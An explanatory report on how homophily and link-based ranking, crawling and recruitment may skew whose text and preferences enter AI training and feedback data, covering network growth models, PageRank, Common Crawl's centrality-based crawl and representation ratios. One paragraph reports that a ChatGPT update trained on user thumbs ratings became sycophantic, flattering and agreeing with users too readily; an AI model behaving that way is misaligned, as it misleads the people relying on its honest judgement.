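# How homophilous networks skew whose preferences reach AI feedback and fine-tuning data

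## What is homophily, and how do people's words and ratings reach an AI model?

Homophily is the tendency of people to link to others like themselves more often than they would by chance. Sociologists have found it in friendship, marriage, work and advice, and the word also covers web pages that link mostly to similar pages. It matters for AI because companies build their models partly from web text, conversations with users, and people's ratings of a model's answers. Companies can't collect all of this from everyone, and if the way they select people or pages follows the links between them, a smaller group could end up with less influence on the model than its numbers warrant. Whether this happens depends on several steps, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

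### Choice and opportunity

If the 1,000 students in a school, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, made friends at random, about 20% of everyone's friends would come from group B. *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier, 2022) uses "minority" for the smaller group, whatever its social standing, so group B is a minority in this sense. If half of a typical group B student's friends come from group B, that is strong homophily, because it is two and a half times the chance level, even though the student has as many friends outside the group as inside it. A group A student whose friends are 80% group A shows no homophily, because that matches the chance level.

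Group B students may befriend one another because they prefer each other's company, or because of whom they meet. Suppose the school teaches its 200 group B students in mixed classes with 200 group A students, and teaches the remaining 600 students separately. If students befriend classmates at random, half of group B's friends will still be from group B, even without any preference for their own group. Researchers call it choice when people favour their own group among those they could befriend, and opportunity when the cause is who is available to meet.

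In *Birds of a Feather*, a review of the sociological research, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) distinguish "baseline" homophily, which group sizes produce on their own, from "inbreeding" homophily, which is whatever exceeds that baseline. Only the excess counts as homophily under the definition given above. They warn against reading the excess as pure choice, because schools, workplaces and clubs sort people before anyone picks a friend. In the American school data they cite, third-graders had two thirds of the cross-race friendships expected by chance, and middle-school students had a tenth. The third-graders also made 88% of their friendships within their own grade at school, so the school's sorting could have had a large effect on who became friends.

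The best measurement of the split comes from *Social capital II* (2022), in which Chetty, Jackson and colleagues studied 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. They measured social class with an index that included neighbourhood income and education. Among people in the lower half, about 39% of friends came from the upper half, where an even mix would give 50%. Chetty and colleagues attributed about half of the difference between the two halves' shares of upper-half friends to exposure, meaning who belonged to the same schools, workplaces, congregations and other groups. They attributed the other half to "friending bias", the tendency to befriend people from the upper half at a lower rate than their presence in the group would predict. That bias was 17% in neighbourhoods and slightly below zero in religious groups. Friending bias may itself partly reflect people's opportunities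 to meet. For example, if a school separates its students by classroom, a school-wide measurement will count the separation as bias.

A search engine, or a recruiter who works through people's contacts, follows links without any record of why people formed them. Homophily from opportunity can therefore skew the selection of data as much as homophily from choice. The distinction matters more for remedies, since mixing the classes would reduce only the homophily that comes from opportunity.

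It also matters for measurement. A common score, the EI index, takes the number of links that leave a group (E, external), subtracts the number that stay inside it (I, internal), and divides by the total:

EI = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when every link is within the group, to +1, when every link goes outside it. The group B student with half of their friendships inside the group scores 0, which looks neutral. The group A student who befriends people at random scores −0.6, which looks quite insular. Both impressions are wrong. Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024), in *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, tested the index on artificial networks with preferences they had set themselves. The index changed linearly with the preference only when the groups were equally large and equally active in forming links. A raw count of in-group links is therefore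 weak evidence of preference in any network with a small minority.

*The Homophily Principle in Social Network Analysis* (Khanam, Srivastava and Mago, 2020) reviews work suggesting that homophily persists online, even though anyone there can reach anyone. One early study found that users of Microsoft's instant messenger talked more with people of similar age, location and language.

### Position in a network

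A network consists of nodes, such as people or web pages, and the links between them. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Web links have a direction, so the useful number for a page is often how many other pages link to it. Karimi and colleagues treat a group's average degree as a rough measure of its visibility.

A centrality score measures how important a node's position is. Degree is the simplest one. PageRank, which Google has used to order search results, gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it. Harmonic centrality gives a page a high score when a reader can reach it from many other pages in few clicks.

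Degrees tend to be very unequal, partly because of preferential attachment, the tendency of new links to go to nodes that already have many. In its simplest form, a page with 1,000 incoming links is a hundred times as likely to receive the next one as a page with ten, so early advantages grow. Homophily can increase or reduce this inequality. Karimi and colleagues found, with a model of a growing network, that homophily's effect on a minority's average degree depends on how strong the homophily is.

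A person's degree, or number of links, can affect their chance of being selected even when nobody intends to favour popular people. Drawing names at random from a full list gives everyone the same chance. But if links are drawn at random and whoever is at the end of them is selected, a person with ten links is ten times as likely to be chosen as a person with one. Karimi and colleagues classify phone call data as this second kind of sample, since each call is a link.

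### Three streams of human data

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. It is trained in stages, each of which uses material from people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each recently published a summary of their training data on a standard European Union form.

Web text comes first and is by far the largest stream. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, as does OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both companies used Common Crawl, a public repository of web pages, and also run their own crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. Developers then filter the collected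 text, which OpenAI says it does "for quality and safety". A community's writing can therefore be missing because no crawler fetched it or because a filter removed it. Both companies stress that their text covers many languages, but neither summary gives the share of any language or community, so outsiders cannot use the summaries to calculate who is missing.

Users of the finished products also supply training data. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when users send feedback, for instance with the thumbs-up button, or otherwise allow it. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that, from September 25, 2025, Anthropic's terms let it use conversations for training unless the user turns the setting off; previously the user had to turn it on. OpenAI may also train on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex,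 unless users opt out. Anthropic may also use data from its own employees, a small group, when they work with unreleased models.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can directly affect how a model treats everyone. In an update on April 25, 2025, OpenAI added these ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal, a number that the model is trained to increase. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal may have been one of several changes that contributed.

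Paid workers produce the third stream. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes hiring workers through data platforms for tasks including "preference selection". Typically, a worker sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses records of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers roughly as the raters would. The developer then trains the main model towards answers that score highly. A modest number of human judgements can therefore guide training on a far larger number of answers that no person has read. Anthropic's description of these workers gives no headcount or breakdown by country or language.

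The order is approximate. Developers can use conversations at more than one stage, and thumbs can do much the same job as paid ratings.

### Being few, being under-sampled and being outvoted

Suppose a company builds an AI tutor for the school described above and asks 100 students to choose between two answers. The company wants the tutor to suit the whole student body, so the 1,000 students are its target population: the people whose preferences the data ought to represent. Ten of the 100 raters turn out to belong to group B. The representation ratio compares a group's share among those selected with its share of the target population:

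representation ratio = share among those selected / share of the target population

Group B's ratio is 10% divided by 20%, or 0.5, where 1 would be proportional. Group A's is 90% divided by 80%, or about 1.13. The same ten missing students halve group B's share but raise group A's by only an eighth, which is one reason a majority may not notice the distortion.

Suppose the company now fixes its sampling, so that 20 of the 100 raters come from group B, the same share as in the school. All 20 prefer short answers, and the other 80 prefer long ones. A tutor that always gives the answer most raters like will give long answers to everybody. Group B now has a representation ratio of exactly 1 but has no effect on the result, because the company combined the ratings by majority. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help.

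A group can also be large in the data and under-sampled at the same time. India accounted for 5.8% of all use of Anthropic's Claude.ai in November 2025, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st of 116 countries after Anthropic adjusted for working-age population. Anthropic's usage index is effectively a representation ratio, since it divides a country's share of Claude.ai use by its share of the world's working-age population. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic put the index at 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. These figures measure use of the product, and the ratios for conversations that reach training could differ because users can opt out and companies filter what they collect.

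Every such ratio depends on the target population, which someone has to choose. Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users and found that about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, close to those fields' share of Claude usage. The same occupations make up 4% of employment in the United States. The ratio is about 7.5 if the target is American workers but about 1 if it is Claude's existing usage, in which case the sample looks representative. No statistical method can settle which target is right, because that depends on whom the model ought to serve.

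### The claim in five links

The full claim is that homophily leaves minority groups with too little influence on AI models and that this shortfall carries forward. It is true only if all of the following are true.

1. The network is homophilous. The people or pages in question must link to their own kind more than chance would produce, and school friendships are no evidence about web pages.
2. Selection follows network position. Better-connected people or pages must have a higher chance of entering the data. A random draw from a complete list would break this link, however homophilous the network. The web is literally made of links, whereas among users and paid raters the network would have to work through something like word of mouth or recruitment by acquaintances.
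3. Those left out have different preferences. If the missing group B students would have picked the same answers as the students who took part, their absence changes nothing in the ratings.
4. Training does not restore their weight. Developers can count scarce data more heavily or make more of it. OpenAI, for one, uses AI-generated text to supplement languages in which specialised training data are scarce.
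5. Model outputs feed later data. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with three earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so a channel from one model to the next exists. Whether a skew passes through it, and whether it grows on the way, needs separate evidence.

If only the fifth link failed, a model could still be skewed, but its successors would not inherit the skew from it. A failure earlier in the chain is more serious for the claim, and a low representation ratio cannot make up for it, because groups are sometimes missing from data for reasons unrelated to networks. Anthropic found that, across countries, 1% higher income per person was associated with a usage index about 0.7% higher. Nigeria's index of 0.2 is good evidence that Nigerians are under-represented among Claude's users, but it is not, on its own, evidence that homophily is the reason.

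## How does homophily push minority groups down a ranking?

Selecting people by network position hurts a minority group only if its members are less connected, and homophily doesn't guarantee that they are. If every student in the school had ten friends, a ranking by number of friends would favour neither group, even if friendships almost never crossed between them. When some people have far more links than others, the harm depends on who attracts the extra links.

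### A network that grows one node at a time

Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, combined homophily with preferential attachment in a simple model. Nodes join a network one at a time, and each newcomer makes the same number of links, m, to nodes that are already there. The newcomer's chance of choosing a particular node depends on that node's degree and on its group:

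chance of choosing node i = (homophily weight × degree of i) / (the same product, summed over all existing nodes)

The weight is h, the homophily parameter, when the two nodes belong to the same group, and 1 − h when they don't. At h = 0.5, group membership makes no difference. At h = 0.8, a newcomer is four times as likely to choose a member of their own group as an equally popular member of the other. Popularity can offset this preference, so an outsider with 40 links is as likely to be chosen as an insider with ten. Links have no direction, as in friendship, so each one adds 1 to the degree of both nodes it connects.

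Call the minority's total degree Ka and the majority's Kb, and let f be the minority's share of newcomers. Each newcomer then raises the minority's total, on average, by

dKa/dt = m × [ f + f × hKa / (hKa + (1 − h)Kb) + (1 − f) × (1 − h)Ka / ((1 − h)Ka + hKb) ]

The term f counts the minority newcomers' own ends of their links. The next term counts links from minority newcomers to their own group, and the last counts links from majority newcomers to the minority. Each newcomer adds 2m link ends, so t newcomers add 2mt. Karimi and colleagues assume that each group's total grows linearly, so the minority's total is Ka = C × m × t. Substituting this into the rate equation leaves C as the only unknown, and a computer can solve for it. Dividing Ka by 2mt gives C/2, the minority's share of all link ends.

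A node's degree grows in proportion to t^β, where the growth exponent β is 1 − f/C for the minority and 1 − (1 − f)/(2 − C) for the majority. This exponent determines how many nodes become very well connected, because the fraction of a group's nodes with more than x times the minimum degree is x^(−1/β). Network researchers usually quote the degree exponent, 1/β + 1, and a larger one means fewer highly connected nodes. Without homophily, β is 1/2 and the degree exponent is 3 for both groups.

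### A 20% minority, worked through

The following example assumes a minority of 20% and a homophily parameter of 0.8. Its numbers are recalculated from the equations above; Karimi and colleagues did not publish them in this form.

Suppose 100 newcomers arrive and make ten links each, which adds 1,000 links and 2,000 link ends. The 20 minority newcomers hold 200 of those ends, one for each link they make. About 87 of their links go to their own group and 113 to the majority, even though they prefer their own group four to one, because most of the available nodes, and most of the popular ones, belong to the majority. The 80 majority newcomers send only about 37 of their 800 links to the minority. The minority therefore gets 200 + 87 + 37 = 324 of the 2,000 ends, or 16.2%.

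That is a representation ratio of 0.81. The average minority node has about 16 links and the average majority node about 21, so minority nodes are disadvantaged but far from excluded.

The minority's position looks much worse at the top of the ranking. The growth exponents are 0.383 for the minority and 0.523 for the majority, which give degree exponents of 3.61 and 2.91. This difference in growth compounds over time. A node that joined with ten links when the network was half its present size now has about 13 if it belongs to the minority and 14 if it belongs to the majority. If it joined when the network was a thousandth of its present size, it now has about 141 or 370. The best-connected nodes are mostly old, so the gap has had the most time to widen among them.

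About 0.24% of minority nodes have more than ten times the minimum degree, compared with 1.2% of majority nodes. Nodes above this threshold make up roughly the top 1% of the network. Since the majority is also four times as large, the minority makes up only 4.8% of this group, compared with 20% of the whole network, a representation ratio of 0.24. The minority's share is 13% among nodes with more than twice the minimum degree, which are about a quarter of the network, and about 1% among nodes with more than 100 times the minimum.

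The minority's share of a sample therefore depends heavily on how the data collector uses the network. Sampling people by drawing links at random gives a sample that is about 16% minority, while taking the best-connected 1% gives about 5%. In a school of 1,000 with these settings, a company that asked the ten best-connected students would get, on average, 0.5 group B students, compared with two in a proportional draw.

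Karimi and colleagues give an example with the same settings in which the top 10% of nodes starts at twice the minimum degree. But their exponents imply a cutoff of about three times the minimum, with a minority share of about 10% above it. The direction of the effect is the same either way.

### Why the effect reverses and then disappears

Solving the equations for other values of the homophily parameter, still with a 20% minority, gives this pattern:

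| Homophily parameter | Minority's share of link ends | Minority's share of nodes above ten times the minimum degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 20% |

Values below 0.5 represent heterophily, a tendency to link to the other group. Heterophily favors the smaller group. At the extreme value of 0, all 800 links from majority newcomers go to the minority, which makes up only a fifth of the nodes. The minority then holds half of all link ends, and its average degree is four times the majority's. Preferential attachment increases this advantage, because the minority nodes that become popular early go on attracting most of the new links.

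Even mild homophily is enough to shrink the minority's share of the best-connected nodes. At a homophily of 0.6, a newcomer prefers their own group by only 1.5 to 1, but the minority's share falls from 20% to 8%.

The minority's ranking recovers when homophily becomes very strong. In the middle of the range, minority newcomers still send many of their links to popular majority nodes, and the majority returns few. Karimi and colleagues put the minority's worst point at a homophily of around 0.8. Minority newcomers keep 44% of their links inside the group at 0.8 and about two thirds at 0.9. At 1.0, no links cross between the groups, so they grow separately, with the same growth exponent of 1/2. A ranking of all the nodes by degree then represents both groups proportionally.

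Under complete segregation, the minority would rank fairly in a complete list, but information would not pass between the groups. Karimi and colleagues simulated a piece of information spreading through networks of 2,000 nodes, with a 20% chance of passing along each link. Once the homophily parameter exceeded about 0.9, the time the information took to cross from one group to the other rose steeply, and at 1.0 it never crossed. Any selection process that starts among the majority and moves along links would slow down in the same way, and at 1.0 it would never reach the minority.

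### Three real networks

Karimi and colleagues then looked for the pattern in real data. They estimated each group's homophily parameter from the group sizes and the number of links inside each group. They then grew artificial networks with the same settings and compared who held the top ranks in the real and artificial networks.

| Network | Size | Minority group | Homophily parameter (minority, majority) | Minority's place among the best connected |
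|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual contacts, Brazil | 16,730 people | Sex workers, 40% | 0, 0 | Above its population share |
| Co-authorship, computer science | 280,200 scientists | Women, 23% | 0.57, 0.56 | Slightly below |
| Citations, statistical physics | 1,853 papers | Classical statistical mechanics, 38% | 0.8, 1.0 | Far below |

A fourth network, from a dating site, was heterophilic, and its minority also did better than its size would suggest. Most of the top-rank shares in the real networks fell within one standard deviation of the artificial networks' results. An earlier version of the work, *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017), also found that the model's degree exponents agreed well with those of the real networks.

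This is decent evidence that the mechanism can produce effects of the size seen in practice, but weaker evidence that it did produce them, because the researchers took the homophily parameters from the same networks they were trying to explain. The sexual contact data are also an easy case, because they record only contacts between sex workers and buyers, which makes complete heterophily true by construction. The co-authorship network is the largest and probably the most typical social network of the three, and its skew was small.

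### PageRank and Who-To-Follow

In the growth model every link is mutual, whereas web links and follows on social media run one way. In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) adapted the model to one-way links. They started with 2,000 nodes and gave each one an activity level, which sets how often it creates a link. An active node chooses a target with a probability proportional to the target's incoming links multiplied by the homophily weight. The two groups can have different homophily parameters, and the researchers tried every combination from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with minorities of 10% to 50%. They grew ten networks for each setting.

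They ranked the nodes of each network with two algorithms. PageRank scores node i as

PR(i) = (1 − α) + α × sum of [ PR(j) / number of links that j makes ]

where the sum covers every node j that links to i, and α is 0.85. Each node in effect divides its own score equally among the nodes it links to. Who-To-Follow is the system Twitter built to suggest accounts. For each user it takes a random walk along the follow links to find a circle of nearby accounts, then recommends accounts connected to that circle that the user doesn't follow yet. Espín-Noboa and colleagues took the top ten recommendations for every user and scored each account by how often it appeared.

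They measured the skew by comparing the minority's share of the top 5%, the top 10% and so on with its share of the whole network, then averaging the differences. They counted a ranking as fair if the average was within five percentage points of zero. Both algorithms under-represented the minority in the top ranks when the majority was homophilic, represented it proportionally when the majority was neutral, and over-represented it when the majority was heterophilic. For instance, when the minority made up 10% of the network, PageRank under-represented it if the majority's homophily parameter was at least 0.7 and no lower than the minority's.

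Espín-Noboa and colleagues also switched preferential attachment and homophily on and off. Preferential attachment alone made individual scores unequal but was fair between the groups. Homophily alone created a skew between groups. Individual scores were more unequal with both mechanisms than with either alone.

The majority's homophily mattered most, because the majority makes most of the links. When the researchers trained a statistical model to predict PageRank's average skew from the network's settings, the majority's homophily accounted for 61% of the predictive importance, the minority's for 31%, and the minority's size for 8%. These percentages depend on the grid of settings they chose to simulate, which real networks may not resemble.

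Karimi and colleagues' equations give a 20% minority about 16% of link ends when both groups are homophilous. If the majority has a parameter of 0.8 and the minority has no preference, the minority's share falls to about 13%. If the settings are reversed, so that only the minority prefers its own, its share rises to about 27%. In this model, then, the harm comes entirely from the majority's preference for its own, and the minority's preference for its own reduces that harm. Espín-Noboa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for directed networks, where a minority facing a homophilous majority needs to be even more homophilous to be ranked fairly.

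In their 2022 review, Karimi and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in face-to-face gatherings such as conferences, where it has a different cause. People there have limited chances to talk, so each conversation between two majority members uses up time that either might have spent with someone from the minority. In their model, most of the variation in the gap came from how the majority mixed.

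Selecting more people from a ranking may reduce the skew in a data collector's sample without removing it. Espín-Noboa and colleagues found that a group which PageRank under-represented in the top 5% often remained under-represented in the top 80%, and concluded that a larger pool doesn't help. That conclusion is too strong for rankings by degree. In the worked case above, the minority's share rose from 5% of the top 1% to 13% of the top quarter, which left it still under-represented, but by much less.

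Homophily may affect PageRank differently from degree. Antunes, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute network models, stochastic approximation, and network sampling and ranking algorithms*, analysed a family of growth models that includes the one from Karimi and colleagues. They proved that, in very large networks, the two groups' degree exponents generally differ but the upper ends of their PageRank distributions thin out at the same rate. As the selection becomes more exclusive, the disadvantaged group's share therefore keeps shrinking towards zero under degree but not under PageRank, although the groups' average PageRank scores can still differ. This fits how PageRank works, since a minority node gains a lot if even one very popular majority node links to it. Results for one centrality score therefore don't automatically apply to another, such as the harmonic centrality that matters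 for web crawling.

Espín-Noboa and colleagues also examined four real networks, two of them made of web links. In a network of 3,159 Wikipedia pages about American politicians, 15% of the pages are about women, and the published link counts imply that those pages receive 11% of the links, a representation ratio of about 0.7. In a network of American political blogs from 2004, left-leaning blogs were a 48% minority and received 49% of the links. The model with both homophily and preferential attachment fitted these two networks best.

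The other two networks fit the theory less well. In a network of Twitter users, those whom researchers had labelled hateful made up 11% of the accounts but received 35% of the retweets, and they were both very homophilous and very active. The remaining network was the set of 1,853 physics papers that Karimi and colleagues had used as their clearest example of a penalised minority. When Espín-Noboa and colleagues accounted for the direction of citations and ranked with PageRank, the best explanation of the results was preferential attachment alone, which creates no skew between groups. The two analyses don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different rankings and different estimates of homophily, but the best real example of the effect appears to depend on how one measures it.

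### The homophily trap

In *Stronger together?*, Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024) showed that when a minority makes up less than 25% of the network in their model, stronger homophily within it makes it fall further behind. They call this a homophily trap. Their model differs from the one in which a minority gains by keeping to itself.

In their model, the chance that two nodes are linked depends only on the homophily parameters of the nodes' groups, with no preferential attachment and no newcomers. Suppose group B, with 200 of the school's 1,000 students, raises its parameter by 0.1. Each group B student gains about 20 friends from the 199 others in the group but loses about 40 from the 800 students in group A. The loss is half of 80 (0.1 times 800) because cross-group friendships depend equally on both groups' parameters, and only one has changed. Each group B student therefore has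 a net loss of about 20 friends, while each group A student loses about ten, so the gap in friend counts grows by about ten.

With 300 students in group B the result is different. Each of them gains about 30 friends and loses 35, while each group A student loses 15, and the gap shrinks by ten. These numbers of friends are too large for a real school, but scaling them all down wouldn't move the threshold. In general, for N people of whom the minority is a fraction f, the minority's average degree minus the majority's changes with the minority's homophily parameter at a rate of

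2Nf − N/2 − 1

which is zero when f is very close to 25% in a large network. The majority's homophily doesn't appear in the formula, so the threshold is the same whatever the majority does.

A minority that crosses the threshold can still lose friends as homophily strengthens. In the example with 300 students, group B lost friends overall and gained only relative to group A. By the same formulas, stronger homophily raises a minority's average degree only if the minority makes up more than a third of the network.

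The growth model and the model from Oliveira and colleagues disagree because they treat avoided links differently. In the growth model, every newcomer makes m links, so a minority member who avoids the majority links to the minority instead. In the model from Oliveira and colleagues, nothing replaces the lost link, and a small group has too few members to make up the difference. A writer who wants five references for a web page will probably find five, which is closer to the growth model. A person at a party who talks only to their own small group may talk to fewer people. The trap therefore seems more relevant to friendship and recruitment than to links between pages. It also concerns only average degree, not the top of a ranking, where the growth model's effects are largest.

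### Chat groups on QQ and WhatsApp

*Chasm in Hegemony* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) studied two large datasets of chat groups, ranked by number of members. It found a more complicated pattern than the steady decline in a minority's share towards the top of a ranking suggested above.

One dataset covers 274 million users and 58.5 million groups on QQ, a Chinese messaging service. Women make up 42.5% of these users, and the researchers labelled a group female-dominated if its share of women was higher than that. They analysed only groups of up to 100 members, which are 99.2% of the total, because QQ's size limits distort the data for larger groups. The other dataset covers political groups on WhatsApp in India in 2018 and 2019. Of those with a clear leaning, 1,198 favoured the ruling party, the BJP, and 465 opposed it, making the opposing groups a 28% minority. Because of privacy concerns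 and sparse data, the researchers used only groups of between 52 and 165 members.

Among the larger groups, the minority's share fell with size, as expected. In the QQ data, the size exponent was 4.00 for female-dominated groups and 3.51 for male-dominated ones, so each doubling in size cuts the ratio of female-dominated to male-dominated groups by nearly 30%. On WhatsApp the exponents were closer, at 2.67 and 2.48. But among the smaller groups, the minority's share rose with size, peaking at about 55 members on QQ and about 85 on WhatsApp. Zhang and colleagues call this a chasm, because looking only at small groups or only at large ones would lead to opposite conclusions about the direction of the bias. They found that the minority's share on Instagram similarly rose and then fell with the number of connections people have.

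Their explanation is that people sometimes join a group because it is already large, which is preferential attachment, and sometimes come across one by chance. If homophily affects only preferential attachment, the majority's groups dominate the top because there are more majority members to join them, while chance encounters allow the minority's groups to grow to a medium size. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the simple version of their model, the minority's share can rise and then fall only if chance encounters exist and homophily acts on preferential attachment in particular. If homophily acts equally on both, the minority's share doesn't rise first. The model of Karimi and colleagues has no chance encounters, so it can't produce the lower half of the pattern.

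A size cut-off for such groups can raise or lower the minority's share of the sample, and the direction is hard to guess in advance. Ignoring very small groups would increase that share, and keeping only the largest would reduce it.

### What the models leave out

These networks show what can happen when selection depends on network position, but they contain no data on who rated an AI model's answers or which pages a developer used for training. They also greatly simplify people, and some of the simplifications could change who ranks lowest.

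Nearly all the models divide everyone into two groups, but real people belong to several at once. Martin-Gutierrez, Cartier van Dissel and Karimi (2024), in *Intersectional inequalities in social networks*, built a model in which a person forms a link only if the other person passes a separate test for each characteristic, such as race and sex. In one simulated network where Black people and women were both minorities, Black women received about half as many links as Black men and about a third as many as White people. Women as a whole did slightly better than men, so a company that checked its sample by sex alone would have missed the disadvantage Black women faced.

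When characteristics are correlated, belonging to two advantaged minorities can be a disadvantage. In one setting, each of two minorities had an advantage when considered separately, but people who belonged to both were at a clear disadvantage. Such reversals provably can't happen in the model when the characteristics are independent. In that case, larger groups do better under homophily, as in the two-group models.

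Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues tested this model on a large survey of friendships in American high schools. They estimated students' preferences by school grade, race and gender, then predicted how far ahead or behind each group would be in how often its members were named as friends. The predictions explained 92% of the variance between groups, but the real gaps were only about two thirds as large as predicted. The researchers' suggested explanation is that friends of friends tend to become friends, which creates links across groups that the model ignores.

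Groups can also differ in how many links they make. Karimi and colleagues assume equal activity in their main results, and report that a minority can improve its ranking by making more links. Antunes and colleagues showed that this gives the minority the larger share of very high degrees if and only if its share of all link ends is greater than its share of the links made. This means the minority must also receive a larger share of links than it makes. The hateful Twitter users may be an example, as they were both more active than other users and retweeted far more often.

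The models also mostly treat a ranking as the end of the process. But a system like Who-To-Follow leads to new links, which change the next ranking. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes a minority that makes up 30% of a network and compares its share of the most visible tenth before and after several algorithms make recommendations. When the majority is homophilic, the change depends on both the minority's size and its homophily, so a single ranking may be a poor guide to a group's position after many rounds.

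## Does link-based crawling and filtering leave minority communities out of web training data?

Web text is the kind of training data most clearly selected through links. Crawlers find many pages through links, and Common Crawl, the public archive that Anthropic and OpenAI both use, also ranks sites by their links to decide how much of each one to fetch. Researchers have measured several ways that minority communities' text is lost before it reaches a training set. Most of the measured losses happen when developers filter the text after crawling, and have little to do with links. There is much less evidence that links themselves keep communities out.

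### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Its archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). Each monthly crawl fetches two to three billion addresses, but the organisation's database of known addresses held 25 billion in August 2023, so it needs a rule for choosing among them.

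For some years it relied on lists of addresses that other companies donated. Common Crawl (2017) then mapped 385 million hosts and the 2.5 billion links between them, and began ranking sites by harmonic centrality, partly because spam has less influence on it. (A host is one named part of a website, such as a blog with its own address, and a domain can contain many hosts.) As Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) explains, the score weights other sites by inverse distance, so nearer ones count for more:

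H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x), over every other site y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of clicks needed to get from site y to site x. A site one click away from x adds 1, a site two clicks away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to x adds nothing.

Suppose the web has only four sites. A and B belong to the majority and link to each other. C and D belong to a smaller community and also link to each other. C links to A, but neither majority site links back. Readers can reach A in one click from B or C and in two from D, so A scores 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5. B scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. Readers can reach C only from D and D only from C, so each scores 1.

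| Site | Incoming links | Score | Score if A also linked to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B (majority) | 1 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| C (minority) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| D (minority) | 1 | 1 | 1.83 |

B, C and D have one incoming link each, so a ranking by incoming links would place them equally. Harmonic centrality ranks B well ahead because its link comes from a site that everyone can reach. Adding one link from A to C would close the gap between the communities.

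In the growth model from Karimi and colleagues, a minority with no links to the majority still ranks proportionally by degree, but it wouldn't by harmonic centrality, which adds up over all the sites that can reach a page. A site in an isolated community of 200 can score at most 199, while a site in a connected majority of 800 can score up to 799. Few real communities are that isolated, and the four-site example suggests that even one link from a well-placed site helps a lot.

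In a reply to Thrush's *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (2022), Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel gives the fullest public account of how Common Crawl uses the score. The process has three main steps.

1. Common Crawl fills its database with addresses from the previous crawl, from a small extra crawl, and from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish. A site's centrality rank sets a limit on how many of its addresses can enter the database. Selection within the limit is partly random.
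2. Each address gets a score, which starts from the centrality of its domain. The score rises with every day since the last fetch, and rises more for new addresses. It falls with every day since the crawler last came across the address, and also if the page returned an error.
3. The crawler skips addresses that score below a threshold. It then takes the highest-scoring addresses from each site until it reaches another limit.

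Centrality therefore affects both whether a site gets into the crawl and how many of its pages do. Replying to Stegrell's *Mixture of questions* (2023), Nagel similarly said that a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses Common Crawl samples. Other parts of the process work against concentration. A page gains points the longer it waits to be crawled, and Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because the crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and avoids overloading their servers.

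### The argument that marginalised communities lose out

Baack concluded that Common Crawl's automated way of finding pages makes content from "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to be included. The phrase refers to a community's standing online, so it could apply to a large group with few websites as well as to a small group. Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each, and read the organization's website, slides and mailing-list discussions.

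The interviews partly support this judgement. The engineer said that about half of the addresses in each monthly crawl had been in an earlier one, which Baack attributes partly to domains like Wikipedia always scoring highly. The director said that a crawl ten times larger would be lower quality because it would reach "lower ranked pages" and collect more junk. A cut-off that excludes junk will also exclude a community's sites if they rank low because few others link to them.

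But Baack argued this without measuring it. Two interviews and a set of documents can show what the rule is, but not how many of a particular community's sites it excludes. The staff told Baack that they want a crawl that is diverse in language and region. The engineer considered it "reasonably representative", although neither interviewee knew how large the whole web is.

In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work at Common Crawl, fitted a statistical model to 51 of its crawls from 2020 to 2025. They estimated that about 40% of the domains in the crawler's pool form a persistent core, which the model treats as present in every crawl, while the rest come and go. They describe the core as well-linked sites, which fits Baack's argument, but they left the comparison with centrality ranks to later work. They also note that no later filter can recover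 a page the crawler never fetched.

### What happens when a crawler follows centrality

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), by another Common Crawl researcher, is the most direct test so far. It simulated fetching only 10% of about three million documents from 532,628 hosts in an early 2024 crawl. A simulated crawl that started with the most central hosts reached 223 top-level domains (the endings of web addresses, such as .org or .uk), compared with 422 for one that fetched from hosts in random order.

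So a strict centrality ordering roughly halved this kind of diversity. Domain endings are a crude measure of which communities are present, since a .com address could belong to almost anyone, and some of the missing endings may have had only a handful of sites. If central hosts have more pages each, part of the drop could also come from a fixed budget covering fewer hosts, which will usually have fewer endings between them.

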